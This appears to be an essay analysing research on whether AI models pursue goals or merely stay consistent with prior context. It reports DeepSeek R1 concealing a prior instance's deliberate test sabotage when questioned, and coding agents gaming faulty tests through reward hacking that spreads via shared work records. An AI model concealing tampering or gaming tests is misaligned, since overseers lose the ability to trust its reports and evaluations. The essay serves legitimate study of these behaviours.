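If the same thing happens in a loop, a score that marks "44 days" as true might only reflect that the model is playing the role of a speaker who has already given that answer. The belief scores that Yang and Jia used to study retractions could have this problem. Researchers would need to check that a classifier still works on unrelated questions after the apology, but its scores on the disputed answer could still be misleading. Lampinen and colleagues measured activity after the answer was in the context, so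 their main results don't show that these changes cause a model's answers.

Role-play might also produce behavior that passes some tests for a goal. If the context presents the assistant as someone who never backs down, a capable model could write many different arguments for 44. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to an actor playing a gangster, whose behavior on stage is weak evidence of what the actor is like. The behavior should stop in a new chat that doesn't suggest the same role.

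### A pull toward consistency

A general tendency to stay consistent with earlier text may itself be a very simple goal. Kumaran and colleagues found some support for this idea: Gemma kept a visible answer letter more often when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own choice.

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but he points out that it has no concept of heat. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it differently. A pull toward consistency is similarly general, since it would preserve 44, 45 or the name of a city. Calling this pull a minimal disposition seems reasonable, but that gives us no reason to expect the model to argue for 44 or hide evidence against it.

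Some models are consistent in a more elaborate way. In *why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 a simple math test with a note from a "previous instance" of the model. The note said the previous instance had made the test too easy, to prevent an accurate assessment of the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. This fell to 7.4% when the note said a whistleblowing developer had done it instead. For other models, it mattered much less who had supposedly tampered with the test.

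In its written reasoning, R1 often appealed to its shared identity with the earlier instance. When the researchers repeatedly replaced such sentences as R1 was writing them, concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so these sentences weren't just a justification after the fact. R1 may also have been copying the earlier instance, which had itself reported seeing nothing suspicious.

The reason given for the tampering also mattered. When the note said the previous instance had done it for fun, R1 concealed it in only one of 86 runs. A pull toward consistency alone should have produced more concealment. R1's behavior therefore looks more goal-directed than a repeated "44 days", because it depended on what the concealment was for.

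### Copying can prolong misbehavior that began for another reason

Even if copying explains why an agent repeats an action, it doesn't explain why the agent took that action the first time. An agent might cheat because that gets its work accepted, and the record of the cheating might then make it or other agents more likely to cheat again.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in AI agents given programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

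When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Fewer agents cheated when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, but 68% still did, compared with 96% without that line.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. The experiment had no matching group that saw an empty record, so it is hard to tell how much the rejected cheats contributed. Elsewhere in the study, the cheating rate among agents who saw an empty record rose from 4 of 68 under the normal instructions to 30 of 68 when agents learned that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

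This sensitivity to what the system would accept resembles the pursuit of a goal. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of copying the example, so the agents reached the same result in different ways. The goal could have been to get work accepted rather than to cheat. That would explain the behavior, and the task had given the agents a reason to want it.

Vaid offers two explanations for the spread. Agents may take the record as permission because it shows that the system tolerates cheating, or they may learn a method from it because it shows code that passes the faulty test. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, but the cheating that followed rejected examples suggests that agents also learned a method.

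Agents copied an accepted cheat in 84 of 84 cases when it appeared as a teammate's and in 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt, so attachment to their own work doesn't explain the results. Seeing an accepted cheat also doesn't make every model cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw one in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

The tendency also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the increase therefore seems to have depended on the earlier conversation, which is consistent with the context keeping the behavior going.

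Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop cheating from spreading. Deletion would remove both the method and any suggestion that cheating was acceptable, so it would help to also test a record that reports the cheat and its rejection but omits the code. If that reduced cheating as much as full deletion did, the visible code would be the likely cause of the spread. Neither test would show why the first agent cheated.
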